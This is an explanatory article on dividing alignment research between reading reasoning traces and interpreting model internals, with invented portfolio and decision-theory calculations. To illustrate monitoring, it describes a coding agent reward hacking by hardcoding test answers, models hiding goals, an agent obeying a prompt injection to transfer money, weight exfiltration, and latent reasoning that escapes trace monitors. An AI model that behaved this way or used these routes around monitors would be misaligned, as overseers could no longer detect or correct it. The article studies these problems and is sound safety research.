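# Dividing alignment research between reasoning traces and model internals when future AI designs are uncertain

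## Reasoning traces, model internals and the question of how to divide effort

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to notice when they do not. Besides a system's actions, researchers have two main kinds of evidence. The first is the reasoning that leading language models have, since 2024, written out at length before they answer or act, which anyone with access can read. The second is the numbers that a network computes on the way to each word, which researchers can record and try to interpret. Reading the text takes few special tools, but interpreting the numbers is harder. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) judged in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reliable tools for overseeing AI agents this way would require further research breakthroughs.

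Reasoning traces are worth reading only as long as models do their important reasoning in them. In September 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI had built its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on a design that lets more of the reasoning happen outside the trace. Researchers and their funders have to decide how to divide their effort between traces and model internals before anyone knows how far later models will go in that direction.

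### How a model writes a trace

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. To produce one token, a transformer passes information up the stack, and each layer transforms the output of the layer below. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay for general readers, says leading models usually have around 100 layers. At the top, the model selects a token and adds it to the text so far, then runs the whole stack again on the longer text.

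A reasoning model uses this loop to write a reasoning trace, also known as a chain of thought (CoT), before it answers a question or runs a command. The trace is for the model's own use, and in it the model can break up a problem, try an approach and abandon it. Older chat models wrote something similar when a user asked them to think step by step, but developers had trained those models to make all their output look helpful and harmless. Developers of reasoning models mostly reward the final answer and don't grade the trace. Korbak and colleagues point out that a trace may therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intent to misbehave.

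Activations are the numbers a network computes while processing its input. At each layer, the activations for each token form a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The token a model writes holds much less information. If the model chooses from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each choice carries at most about 17 bits, so most of what the network computed doesn't appear in the text. The patterns in the vectors come from training, which doesn't label them, so researchers have to discover what they represent.

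In a standard transformer, the text is nonetheless part of the computation. A layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but information can get from a late layer back to an early one only through the tokens the model outputs. A long enough chain of steps, each depending on the last, therefore has to pass through the text at some point.

### One misbehaving agent, two ways of catching it

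Suppose a coding agent has to repair a function that reads dates, and the task counts as finished when three tests pass. After two failed attempts, the agent rewrites the function to return the expected answers for the three test dates. The tests pass, but the function is still broken. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets the reward without doing the task.

A trace monitor is a person or, usually, a second language model that reads the trace for signs of misbehaviour. Suppose the trace contains the lines "The tests only check three dates. I can return those values directly." The monitor receives the trace, the task and a short description of what counts as cheating, and returns a suspicion score of 0.95. This exceeds the developer's limit of 0.8, so the software blocks the edit and sends the case to an engineer. The monitor did not need training on this particular trick.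 Real traces can be at least as explicit; Korbak and colleagues cite examples that include "Let's hack".

A probe is a small classifier that engineers train on activations to detect one property. To build one for this agent, they collect a few thousand earlier episodes, label each as honest or cheating, and record the activation vector *h* at a chosen layer. They then fit a list of weights *w* and an offset *b* so that the score

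p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

comes out near 1 on the cheating episodes and near 0 on the honest ones. When the agent starts on the date function, the probe computes p at every token. Suppose p climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 while the agent is still reading the test file, before any edit exists. That is an early warning, and it costs almost nothing to compute. But the score comes without an explanation, and it depends heavily on the labels. If the training episodes showed agents deleting tests, the probe may miss an agent that copies in the answers, or it may fire when an honest agent reads a comment about cheating.

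Now change the trace to "I'll simplify the function and run the tests again." The trace monitor has little to go on, though a monitor that also reads the edit can still see the three copied answers. The probe may or may not fire, depending on whether the activations still resemble those in its training episodes. In practice developers rarely rely on the trace alone. It is typical, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), to have one leading AI agent review both the actions and the reasoning text of another. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the British government.)

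Probes are the simplest part of interpretability, the study of model internals, which also includes attempts to explain step by step how a network arrives at its output. Jordan Taylor, a researcher at the institute, has said his impression is that overseers can currently catch most models that deliberately do something bad, for instance by reading their traces. He also thinks researchers can usually find a hidden goal that others have built into a model as a test, for instance by examining its internals. However, these goals may be easier to expose than one a model acquired in ordinary training.

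### Monitorability and faithfulness

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability by how well a monitor can predict chosen facts about what an agent does. The fact may be misbehaviour, such as the copied answers above, or something harmless, such as whether the agent used a particular theorem. The result depends on both how capable the monitor is and how readable the agent is. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, uses the word more narrowly, for what makes the monitored system easier or harder to watch. The difference matters when scores change over time, because under OpenAI's definition a score can rise when the monitor improves, even if the agent has become harder to read.

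UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the term more broadly still, as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. None of these definitions limits monitorability to text. OpenAI's researchers list activations among a monitor's possible inputs, and they suggest that their tests could also assess monitors based on interpretability. Researchers can therefore compare a trace monitor and a probe on the same task, which helps anyone choosing which of the two to fund.

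Faithfulness is a different property. A trace is faithful if it reports the true cause of the model's answer. Researchers usually test this by putting a hint to the answer in the question, picking out the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and checking whether the trace mentions it. In an Anthropic experiment of April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report. Counting mentions may be too strict a test. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing by name. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed this test were rated faithful by other measures.

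An unfaithful trace can still be highly monitorable. Suppose the coding agent copies the answers because past training rewarded fast completion, but writes in its trace that it is doing so because the user is in a hurry. The stated cause is false, but the monitor can still detect that the agent is about to cheat. A faithful trace might also be impossible to monitor, if it records every real cause in a shorthand that no reader can follow. Explaining a model's decisions requires faithfulness, while stopping a harmful action in time requires monitorability. Most of the dispute over how to divide research effort concerns monitorability.

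### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Latent reasoning, informally called neuralese, is multi-step reasoning that a model carries out in its activations and never writes as text. Every transformer does some of it, since each pass through the layers is a sequence of steps that nobody sees. The important quantity for oversight is how many of these steps a model can take in a row before it has to write something down. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* calls this quantity opaque serial depth and proposes that companies report it, with outside verification.

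Recurrent depth increases that number without adding layers. Astral Codex Ten illustrates it with a model of four layers. In an ordinary pass, information goes through layers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the model produces a token. In the looped version, the output of layer 3 goes back into layer 2, and the information runs through that pair three times before it moves on:

1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

The model still has four layers, but it has processed the information in eight steps. In general, a model with *a* layers before the loop, *k* layers inside it and *c* layers after it has a depth of a + kL + c when it runs the loop L times, which here is 1 + 2×3 + 1 = 8. Extra loops do not fully replace extra layers, because repeating a layer, unlike adding one, gives the model no new room to store knowledge. On some reasoning tasks, however, *k* layers looped L times can come close to an ordinary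 model with kL layers, according to a 2025 Google paper described by the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026).

As a rough illustration, suppose a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers of sequential processing. A model with a depth of 100 needs at least ten passes, so it must carry intermediate results forward in written tokens at least nine times. At a depth of 200, the minimum falls to four. A model that reached a depth of 1,000 by looping could act without writing anything first. Real models write far more than the minimum, so these figures are lower bounds and a poor guide to a typical trace. The minimum depends on total depth, whether it comes from loops or from more layers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, relied on this point when he responded to the reports about Astra, writing that the depth of OpenAI's most advanced models is within a factor of two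 of GPT-4's.

Some experimental designs go further than looping inside a single pass. They feed a vector back as the next input in place of a token, and can repeat this for many steps. A large model that reasoned only this way could leave no trace.

### Three trajectories

Three possible futures cover most of what matters in deciding how to divide effort. All three concern the most capable models, whose misbehaviour could do the most harm.

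In the legible trajectory, important reasoning stays in text that people can read. Research on traces is useful immediately because better monitors, tests and training practices apply directly to the models in use. Work on internals still has some value because it can cover harmful acts that need little reasoning and check whether the passages a monitor relies on actually influenced the model. But each internals tool has to compete with monitors that read the text directly and need few resources.

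In the mixed trajectory, some of the important reasoning moves from the trace into the model's internals. Traces still expose some misbehaviour, but a harmless-looking trace is only weak evidence of safety. The value of internals work then depends on how much it catches that trace monitoring misses. A probe that catches cases missing from the text may be worth more than any further improvement to the trace monitor, but one that catches the same cases as the monitor adds little. Current models may already be partway to this trajectory. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that models of this class could evade the company's trace monitors under adversarial conditions.

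In the latent trajectory, most of the important reasoning happens in activations. Trace research loses most of its value for the newest models, though it remains useful for older ones, and internals work becomes the main way to learn what a model is planning. Internals work may still fail, because methods developed on ordinary transformers may transfer poorly to looped ones. The same design change could therefore make the research more necessary and less productive. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly judged in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that interpretability could one day match or exceed trace monitoring but does not yet.

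Written reasoning can also become unreadable if training pushes it towards a private code. This hinders trace monitoring as much as reasoning that moves into the model's internals, so such a model belongs with the mixed or the latent trajectory, depending on how much of the reasoning a reader can no longer recover.

### Chronology

- **September 2024.** OpenAI releases a preview of o1, and reasoning models with readable traces begin to spread.
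- **July 2025.** Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK institute and other organisations publish the joint paper by Korbak and colleagues, an appeal to developers to treat readable reasoning as a useful but fragile safety asset.
- **December 2025 to January 2026.** OpenAI and METR publish methods for measuring monitorability. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers prefer, other things being equal, designs that need written text for long reasoning.
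- **21 May 2026.** UK AISI publishes a report on how oversight of AI systems could become harder.
- **1 September 2026.** The Information, a technology publication, reports that Astra uses recurrent depth. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, says that if true this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, relates.
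- **2 September 2026.** Pachocki replies. He calls the reporting confused but, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes, does not deny that Astra uses the technique. He adds that trace monitoring is fragile and is losing ground for reasons unrelated to architecture, according to the translation of his post in IT之家's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026).
- **2 December 2026.** UK AISI publishes its primer on monitorability, together with a technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*.

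### What there is to divide

The question concerns researchers and research engineers who could switch projects. They work in the safety teams of AI companies, in government institutes, in independent organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, and in universities. Individual projects are often small. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will place six people inside the company for four months, or two person-years of work. Their work will include assessing whether the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion would be detectable. Another assessor, Goodfire, will send interpretability researchers to analyse model internals. When projects are this small, moving a dozen people from one kind of work to the other is a substantial change.

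The compute to be divided is what researchers use to run monitors over large sets of test episodes, store and analyse activations, and train small models with and without loops to compare them. A company's day-to-day spending on monitoring its own products is an operating cost and is not counted here. The money is grants and research budgets not yet committed to a project or a salary.

A sensible period to plan for is 2027 and 2028. Two years gives a researcher time to learn a new specialism and produce something with it. Developers will probably release several generations of models in that time, so funders can revise the split as evidence comes in. The question is how to divide the researcher time, research compute and uncommitted money available in those years among four uses: reasoning traces, model internals, experiments that would show which trajectory is under way, and safeguards such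 as logging and access limits that work wherever the reasoning happens.

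## How to reason about a research portfolio, with a worked example

A funder dividing two years of researcher time has to choose projects before knowing how AI will develop, though their value depends on it. The funder may learn more along the way. Economists and decision theorists have studied problems of this kind since the 1950s. A funder can use their methods to turn beliefs about AI's trajectory into a split of researcher time, and to decide how much to spend on improving those beliefs, but not to predict the trajectory itself.

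### Covering more than one future

The portfolio argument in AI safety is older than reasoning models. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) argued that because nobody knew what design advanced AI would have, research teams should work from different assumptions about it, such as how closely future systems would resemble current ones. At least some of those assumptions would then probably be right. She considered a line of research worthwhile if it helped to cover the space of reasonable assumptions. Her example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose work was controversial but relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

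Trace research assumes that future models will write out their reasoning, as today's do, and much internals work assumes that they will have similar architectures to today's. Krakovna's criterion supports doing some of each, but it doesn't determine how much, because a reasonable assumption may have a probability of 5% or 50%, and the research that depends on it may be easy or nearly hopeless.

Financial portfolios are an imperfect guide here. Investors spread their money over many shares mainly to make the total less variable, and they accept a somewhat lower expected return in exchange. A funder who wants to reduce the expected harm from AI has no reason to make that trade, so splitting the budget is worthwhile only if it raises the expected benefit. It can do so if the fiftieth researcher on a topic adds less than the first.

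### Neglectedness and diminishing returns

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields that contain many different problems. If R is the amount of resources a field has received and B is the benefit, then over a reasonable range

B = k · log(R) + constant

Each doubling of R adds the same benefit, and the value of one more unit is proportional to 1/R. So one more researcher is worth four times as much in a field of 50 people as in an equally important field of 200. This formalizes the usual argument for working on neglected problems.

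As evidence, Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has followed a roughly straight line over time, while the resources spent on developing them have grown exponentially. He accepts that easier early discoveries may not be the only cause. He also expects the law to fail at the beginning of a field, when returns may be higher, and at the end, when they may be lower. A study he cites, by Roland Wagner-Döbler, found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number in mature fields and with its square root in young ones, although the number of contributors may be a poor measure of progress. With square-root returns, four times as many people produce twice as much.

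### Parallel paths

Returns can also diminish because a problem needs only one solution. Suppose several teams try different methods, each with an independent probability p of success and a cost c, and the first success is worth B. With n teams, the expected gain is

B · [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] − n · c

If each team has an independent probability p of achieving a result worth B, and n teams are already funded, another team is worth adding as long as B · p · (1 − p)ⁿ is greater than its cost, c. When B is 100 and c is 5, six teams are worth funding if p is 0.3, but only two if p is 0.8. Teams that share an assumption add less than the formula predicts because they tend to fail together. Trace and internals research complement each other better than independent methods in one respect, because the shift to latent reasoning that would most damage trace research would also make internals research more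 necessary.

The funder doesn't have to fund every path to completion. Nelson studied this for the US Air Force at the research organisation RAND in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959; journal version 1961). He found that the case for parallel development was clearest when the technical advance was large, the best design was very uncertain, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system.

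Suppose two designs are each equally likely to be worth 100 or 60. A prototype costs 3 and shows which value is correct, and finishing a design costs another 50. Building one prototype and finishing that design yields 80 − 53 = 27 on average. Building both prototypes and finishing the better design yields 90 − 56 = 34. The second prototype raises the average value of the finished design by 10 and costs 3, but if prototypes revealed nothing, building it would lose 3. The argument in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* also depends on early work reducing the uncertainty substantially. Small trace and internals projects can serve as prototypes only if their early results help predict which would be useful at full scale.

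### The value of information

Ronald Howard gave a general method for pricing information in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*. In his example, a construction company bids for a contract without seeing its rivals' bids, and he asked how much the company should pay to learn the lowest of them.

A simplified version shows the method. The job would cost the company 500, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be 800 or 1,200. If the company bids just under 800, it is sure to make about 300. If it bids just under 1,200, it makes about 700 half of the time and nothing otherwise, or 350 on average, so this is the better bid. If it knew the rival bid, it could go just below it each time and make 300 or 700, or 500 on average. The information is worth 500 − 350 = 150. In general, if V(a, θ) is the value of action a when the unknown fact is θ, and E is the average over the possible facts,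 then

value of perfect information = E[maxₐ V(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[V(a, θ)]

On the left of the minus sign, the decision-maker learns θ before choosing, and on the right, they choose without knowing it. If the job cost the company 1,300, it wouldn't bid in either case, so learning the same fact about its rival would be worth nothing. The method is the same for imperfect information, except that the decision-maker picks the best action after each report a source might give, and the average is taken over those reports.

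### Keeping a choice open

If the first decision is hard to reverse, it may be better to wait, because information often arrives later. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the idea economists now call quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

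Suppose a dam would bring in 2 in its first year and 10 afterwards. Preserving the valley is worth either 18 or 0, with equal probability, and the developer will learn which in a year. Building now is worth 12. A developer who waits can preserve the valley if it is worth 18 and build if it isn't, which is worth (18 + 10)/2 = 14 on average. Without learning the valley's value, a developer who waited would build the dam for 10, since the valley is worth only 9 on average. The chance to learn therefore adds 4 to the value of waiting, which is more than the 2 lost in the first year.

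Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar argument for business investment in a 1994 book, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the two ideas are related. The OECD gives fishing fleets as an example of equipment that is hard to convert to another use. Years of training in a narrow specialism are somewhat similar, so skills that work on both traces and internals deserve extra weight.

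However, the original argument assumes that the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land, which Hanemann (1985) calls independent learning in *Quasi-Option Value*. A research funder can learn some things only by funding the work. Nobody will find out how well probes work on looped models without building some, so a funder learns nothing about that by waiting, and a small early start may be the better way to keep options open. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that some of the standard conclusions change when a decision-maker can choose any level of development instead of all or nothing, as a funder can when splitting research effort.

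### When to do the work

Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* weighs reasons to work early against reasons to wait. The main reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness. People working far ahead of a threat know less about it and may solve the wrong problem. He thought it plausible that specific research done at that time was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. But some work is worth more when done early, because it may correct the direction of a field, improve skills, attract more people, or begin a series of steps that can't all happen at once. Nearsightedness also matters less for money and general skills, because people can redirect them. On this argument, experiments that show where reasoning is heading and training that researchers can use on either side should both come early in the two years.

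Ord was thinking about risks that he expected to be decades away. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added a reason for doing direct work early. If a problem comes soon, only the people working now can help with it, so it will have received less work in total by the time it matters. Let S be the problem of making AI safe if it arrives within 20 years, and L the same problem if it arrives in the five decades after that. The value of a little extra work on S, relative to L, is then

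v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)]

where p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant present work would be to it, and r is the total effort it will have received by the deadline. The last ratio is upside down because of logarithmic returns, under which extra work is worth 1/r. The median estimates from researchers at his institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Extra work on the less likely problem was therefore about three times as valuable. But in an alternative model, where work done now attracts more work later, the median estimates favoured the later problem by about half.

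The same reasoning applies to an early shift to latent reasoning, which would leave internals researchers little time to prepare. Preparing for it may therefore deserve more effort than its probability alone suggests, though there is a risk of overdoing this. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord suspected that people already working on AI risk might be betting too heavily on transformative AI arriving early. He put the chance of it arriving within five years at about one in five, so a project that needs five years to produce results keeps roughly 80% of its value. A simulation in Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* supported faster spending, including for strategies that work in a wide variety of worlds. However, the model holds the rate of diminishing returns constant over time and, as the paper acknowledges, handles research by others poorly.

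### An invented example with 100 researchers

The numbers in this example are invented. A funder has 100 researchers and assigns T of them to reasoning traces and M to model internals. If reasoning stays legible, their work is worth 3√T + √M points. If reasoning becomes latent, their work is worth 0.5√T + 3√M points. The funder thinks there is a 0.6 chance that reasoning stays legible. For simplicity, the example leaves out the mixed trajectory and treats researchers as interchangeable. It also treats the probability as fixed, though some research might change it.

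The square roots follow the pattern Wagner-Döbler found for young fields. In the legible future, the first 25 people working on traces produce 15 points, and it takes another 75 to produce 15 more.

The funder first averages over the two futures. The weight on √T is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 2, and the weight on √M is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8, so the expected value is

2√T + 1.8√M

At the best split, one more researcher adds the same value to either side, so 2/√T = 1.8/√M. This gives T/M = (2/1.8)² ≈ 1.23, or about 55 researchers on traces and 45 on internals.

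| Traces / internals | Value if legible | Value if latent | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 30.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 55 / 45 | 29.0 | 23.8 | 26.9 |
| 0 / 100 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 18.0 |

Compared with putting everyone on traces, the split gives up only one point if reasoning stays legible and gains almost 19 if it doesn't.

Diminishing returns, more than uncertainty, are the reason to split the researchers. Even if the funder were certain that reasoning would stay legible, the best split would still send 10 people to internals. If the uncertainty remained but returns didn't diminish, the two values would be 3T + M and 0.5T + 3M. Each researcher would then add, on average, 2 points on traces or 1.8 on internals, however many were already there. The funder should then put all 100 on traces, despite a 40% chance that this is the wrong choice.

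The funder accounts for neglectedness by counting the researchers it doesn't control. Suppose 60 researchers elsewhere already work on internals and none on traces. The best division of all 160 is still about 55% to 45%, or 88 on traces and 72 on internals. Since 60 of those 72 are already in place, the funder should assign 88 of its own people to traces and 12 to internals.

### Information and mobility in the example

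If the funder learned which case would occur before assigning anyone, it would choose a 90 to 10 split in the legible case, worth 31.6 points, and a 3 to 97 split in the latent case, worth 30.4. The probability-weighted average is 31.1, so perfect information is worth 31.1 − 26.9 = 4.2 points.

A real experiment would be less reliable. Suppose a test gives the right answer 80% of the time in either future. It reports "legible" with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, and that report raises the chance of the legible future to 0.48/0.56, or 86%. The funder then moves to a split of 81 to 19. After a report of "latent", the chance falls to 27%, and the best split is 19 to 81. These plans are worth 29.4 and 27.2. Their average, weighted by the probability of each report, is 28.4, so the test is worth about 1.5 points. A test that is right 60% of the time is worth less than 0.2.

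These values limit how many researchers the funder should assign to testing. If the 80% test produced a result immediately, the funder could assign up to 10 of the 100 researchers to it and still do slightly better than without the test. For the 60% test, the limit is one researcher.

A test is worth nothing if no result would change the funder's decision. Suppose a funder puts the chance of the legible future at 90% and must assign either all researchers to traces or all to internals. A "latent" result from the 80% test would lower that chance to 69%, but assigning everyone to traces would still be the better choice. If the same funder could divide the researchers, the test would be worth 0.2 points, because a small change in belief would lead to a small change in the split.

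So far everyone has been free to move. Now suppose the funder learns whether reasoning will stay legible or turn latent only after setting up the 55 to 45 split, when just 20 people can switch. The funder can change the split to 75 to 25 if reasoning stays legible, worth 31.0, or to 35 to 65 if it turns latent, worth 27.1. The average is 29.4, a gain of 2.5 over never finding out. This is about 60% of the 4.2 that perfect information was worth at the start. If the funder finds out halfway through the two years, the gain applies only to the second year and is roughly half as large.

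The next table shows the gain in points for different combinations of test and mobility, always starting from the 55 to 45 split.

| | Nobody can move | 10 can move | 20 can move | Everyone can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test right 80% of the time | 0 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Perfect information | 0 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 4.2 |

Better information and the ability to move people between projects each make the other more valuable. Replacing the 80% test with perfect information adds 0.6 points when 10 people can move and 2.7 when everyone can. Raising the number of people who can move from 10 to 20 adds 0.5 points with the 80% test and 1.1 with perfect information. Someone who funds experiments on the direction of AI reasoning should therefore ask who would change projects because of the results. Retraining people to be flexible also does little good if they won't get reliable information to act on.

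Knowing that only 20 people can move gives the funder little reason to start from a more flexible split. Starting at 50 to 50 does 0.04 points better once the news arrives, but 0.04 points worse over any full period before it. Option value matters little here because a funder who has already divided the researchers is never far from the split that suits either future. It would matter much more to someone who had to commit everyone to one side.

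### Different returns and different odds

Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic returns would suit more mature fields. We can try them by replacing each √x in the example with ln(1 + x), where adding 1 keeps the value of an empty field at zero. The table compares logarithmic returns with square-root returns and with returns that don't diminish.

| Returns | Best split | Best split if legible is certain | Perfect information, as a share of the best split's value |
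|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 50% |
| Square root | 55 / 45 | 90 / 10 | 16% |
| Logarithmic | 53 / 47 | about 75 / 25 | 5% |

With logarithmic returns, the best split hardly changes, but the case for dividing effort becomes stronger. Even a funder who was sure of the legible future would keep about a quarter of the researchers on internals. Information about which future will arrive is worth less because a mixed group already does fairly well in both, and this effect grows as returns diminish faster.

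Going back to square roots, the chance of the legible future has a large effect on the split.

| Chance of legible future | Best split | Value of perfect information | Points lost by staying at 55 / 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21 / 79 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 43 / 57 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 55 / 45 | 4.2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 76 / 24 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 84 / 16 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Around the middle of the table, a change of 0.1 in the probability moves about 11 researchers, but a funder who doesn't move them loses little value. For example, someone who uses 0.6 when a better estimate would have been 0.5 loses 0.2 points out of more than 26.

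### Are invented inputs worth calculating with?

One objection is that numbers like 26.9 are more precise than the inputs justify. Nobody has measured how many points a researcher working on traces produces, and nobody knows whether the right probability is 0.6 or 0.3. A calculation can make a guess look like a finding, and a funder may then defend the guess because it came from a formula.

Asking experts doesn't remove the problem. In Cotton-Barratt's exercise, estimates of how much more effort the later problem would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times. Multiplying the lowest answers to his three questions gives a ratio of about 0.12, which strongly favours work on the later problem, while multiplying the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt noted that switching between people's estimates might reverse the conclusion, and he hesitated to take the output at face value. He still thought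 the models were useful, partly because they helped identify which estimates to work on further.

A funder can change one input at a time and see how the best split changes, which partly answers the objection. In the example, two people whose probabilities for the legible future differ by 0.1 would lose almost nothing by adopting either one's split, so they have little reason to settle the argument first. The usefulness of internals work in the latent future matters about as much as that probability. If existing methods transfer poorly to looped models and the 3 in front of √M becomes 1.5, the best split moves to 74 to 26, as it would if the chance of the legible future rose to about 0.77.

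But changing the inputs one by one can't reveal a mistake in the form of the model. With square roots, even a tiny group produces something, but some research may need a minimum number of people to be useful. Suppose an internals group with fewer than 60 members achieves nothing. The original split, with 45 people on internals, is then worth 14.8 points, less than the 20 from putting everyone on traces. The best plan becomes 40 people on traces and 60 on internals, worth 26.6. An error about the minimum size could lose this funder almost 12 points, about sixty times as much as an error of 0.1 in the probability.

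## The case for concentrating on reasoning traces

The argument for assigning most researchers to reasoning traces is that this work is more likely to produce useful results in 2027 and 2028. A capable language model can already monitor traces without special training, while reliable tools for reading model internals still depend on breakthroughs whose timing nobody can predict. Traces may also become harder to read, which is a reason to study them now.

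Korbak and colleagues made most of this argument in July 2025. Their paper has 41 authors, including Pachocki and Greenblatt, who reacted very differently to the reports about Astra the following year. Its endorsers include Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever. But Korbak and colleagues jointly recommended trace monitoring only as an addition to existing safety research, which is a weaker position than concentrating on traces.

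### Why a trace might reveal a plan

A transformer can take only a limited number of steps before it writes a token. On hard tasks, the reasoning trace therefore serves as what Korbak and colleagues call working memory, like the paper someone uses to multiply two long numbers.

Models first learn from enormous amounts of human writing and tend to keep using words roughly as people do, although in principle a model could write its intermediate results in a private code. The paper uses the term "externalized reasoning property" for the claim that a transformer must use its trace as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand the trace by default.

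The authors think many of the most severe risks probably involve difficult tasks, especially those that require planning ahead and avoiding detection. For example, an AI system might secretly copy its own weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, to an outside computer. If that takes long reasoning, the model will have to write some of it down.

As long as developers reward only the final result, training does not directly push the model to remove a plan to cheat from its reasoning trace, so a monitor can find the plan before the agent acts.

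None of this guarantees that a monitor will see the important part of a model's reasoning. The externalized reasoning property implies that some of the reasoning appears in the text, but it doesn't specify which part. A model may need very few steps to decide to sabotage a program, even though writing the sabotaged code takes many. It could make the decision in its activations and write out only technical work that looks harmless. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

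They also separate two reasons why a model might reveal its plans: it needs to write them out to do the task (necessity), or it tends to think out loud (propensity). The coding agent that copied three expected answers into its function used a trick too simple to need writing out, so its trace exposed the cheating only because of propensity. A monitor that relies on propensity may catch a great deal today but much less if the tendency fades. One that relies on necessity should last longer, until models can do the task internally or learn to disguise what they write. They say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far comes from each.

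### What researchers already learn from traces

Traces can explain actions that are ambiguous on their own. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions for an AI agent in a web page or document. Korbak and colleagues quote an agent that wrote, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". The transfer alone might not show a monitor whether the user had asked for it. Researchers have also found traces in which models pretended to have desirable goals while pursuing others.

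Testers use reasoning traces to check their own experiments. An agent may fail a test because the software has a bug, pass because it remembers the answer, or behave well because it has recognised that it is being tested. The final score doesn't distinguish these cases from real inability, skill or good behaviour, but the trace often does. Better tools for reading traces would therefore help many safety researchers who don't work on monitoring, which strengthens the case for building them.

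### Three ways to test a monitor

Striking quotations don't show how often monitoring succeeds. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, introduced 13 evaluations that use three methods and 24 environments, or task settings.

In an intervention evaluation, researchers run the same questions with and without a change such as an added hint, and measure its effect on the model's behaviour. The monitor then has to find evidence of that influence. A process evaluation uses problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires particular theorems. Human experts list them, and the monitor has to identify the one the model used. In an outcome-property evaluation, researchers measure some property of the output independently and ask the monitor to predict it. For example, they give an agent a coding task that is impossible to complete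 without cheating and check whether the monitor detects when the agent cheats.

The main score combines two rates. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly leaves alone. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), a later study that reuses six of the evaluations, defines the g-mean as the geometric mean of the two. OpenAI plots its square, which is simply their product:

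g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Suppose an agent cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs. A monitor flags 80 of the 100 and also flags 90 of the 900 honest runs. Its score is its sensitivity (0.8) multiplied by its specificity (0.9), or 0.72. A monitor that never flagged anything would be right in 90% of the runs but would score 0. One that flagged half of all runs at random would score about 0.25.

Intervention evaluations are harder to score, because nobody can observe what a model would have done in the same run without the hint. Suppose a model chooses answer C in 20 of 100 runs without a hint and in 70 of 100 with one. If the hint never turns the model away from C, it caused about 50 of those 70 choices, but no one knows which 50. A monitor that flags 40 of the 70 may have caught anywhere from 20 to 40 of the choices the hint caused, so its sensitivity is somewhere between 40% and 80%. *Learning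 to Be Monitored* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds of this kind for what it calls causal recall. A small difference between two models' scores may mean little if their ranges overlap.

### Traces against actions

OpenAI's researchers found that monitors that saw the trace were substantially more effective in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. They described most leading reasoning models as fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Besides OpenAI's own models, they tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small model from DeepSeek, whose full traces they could access.

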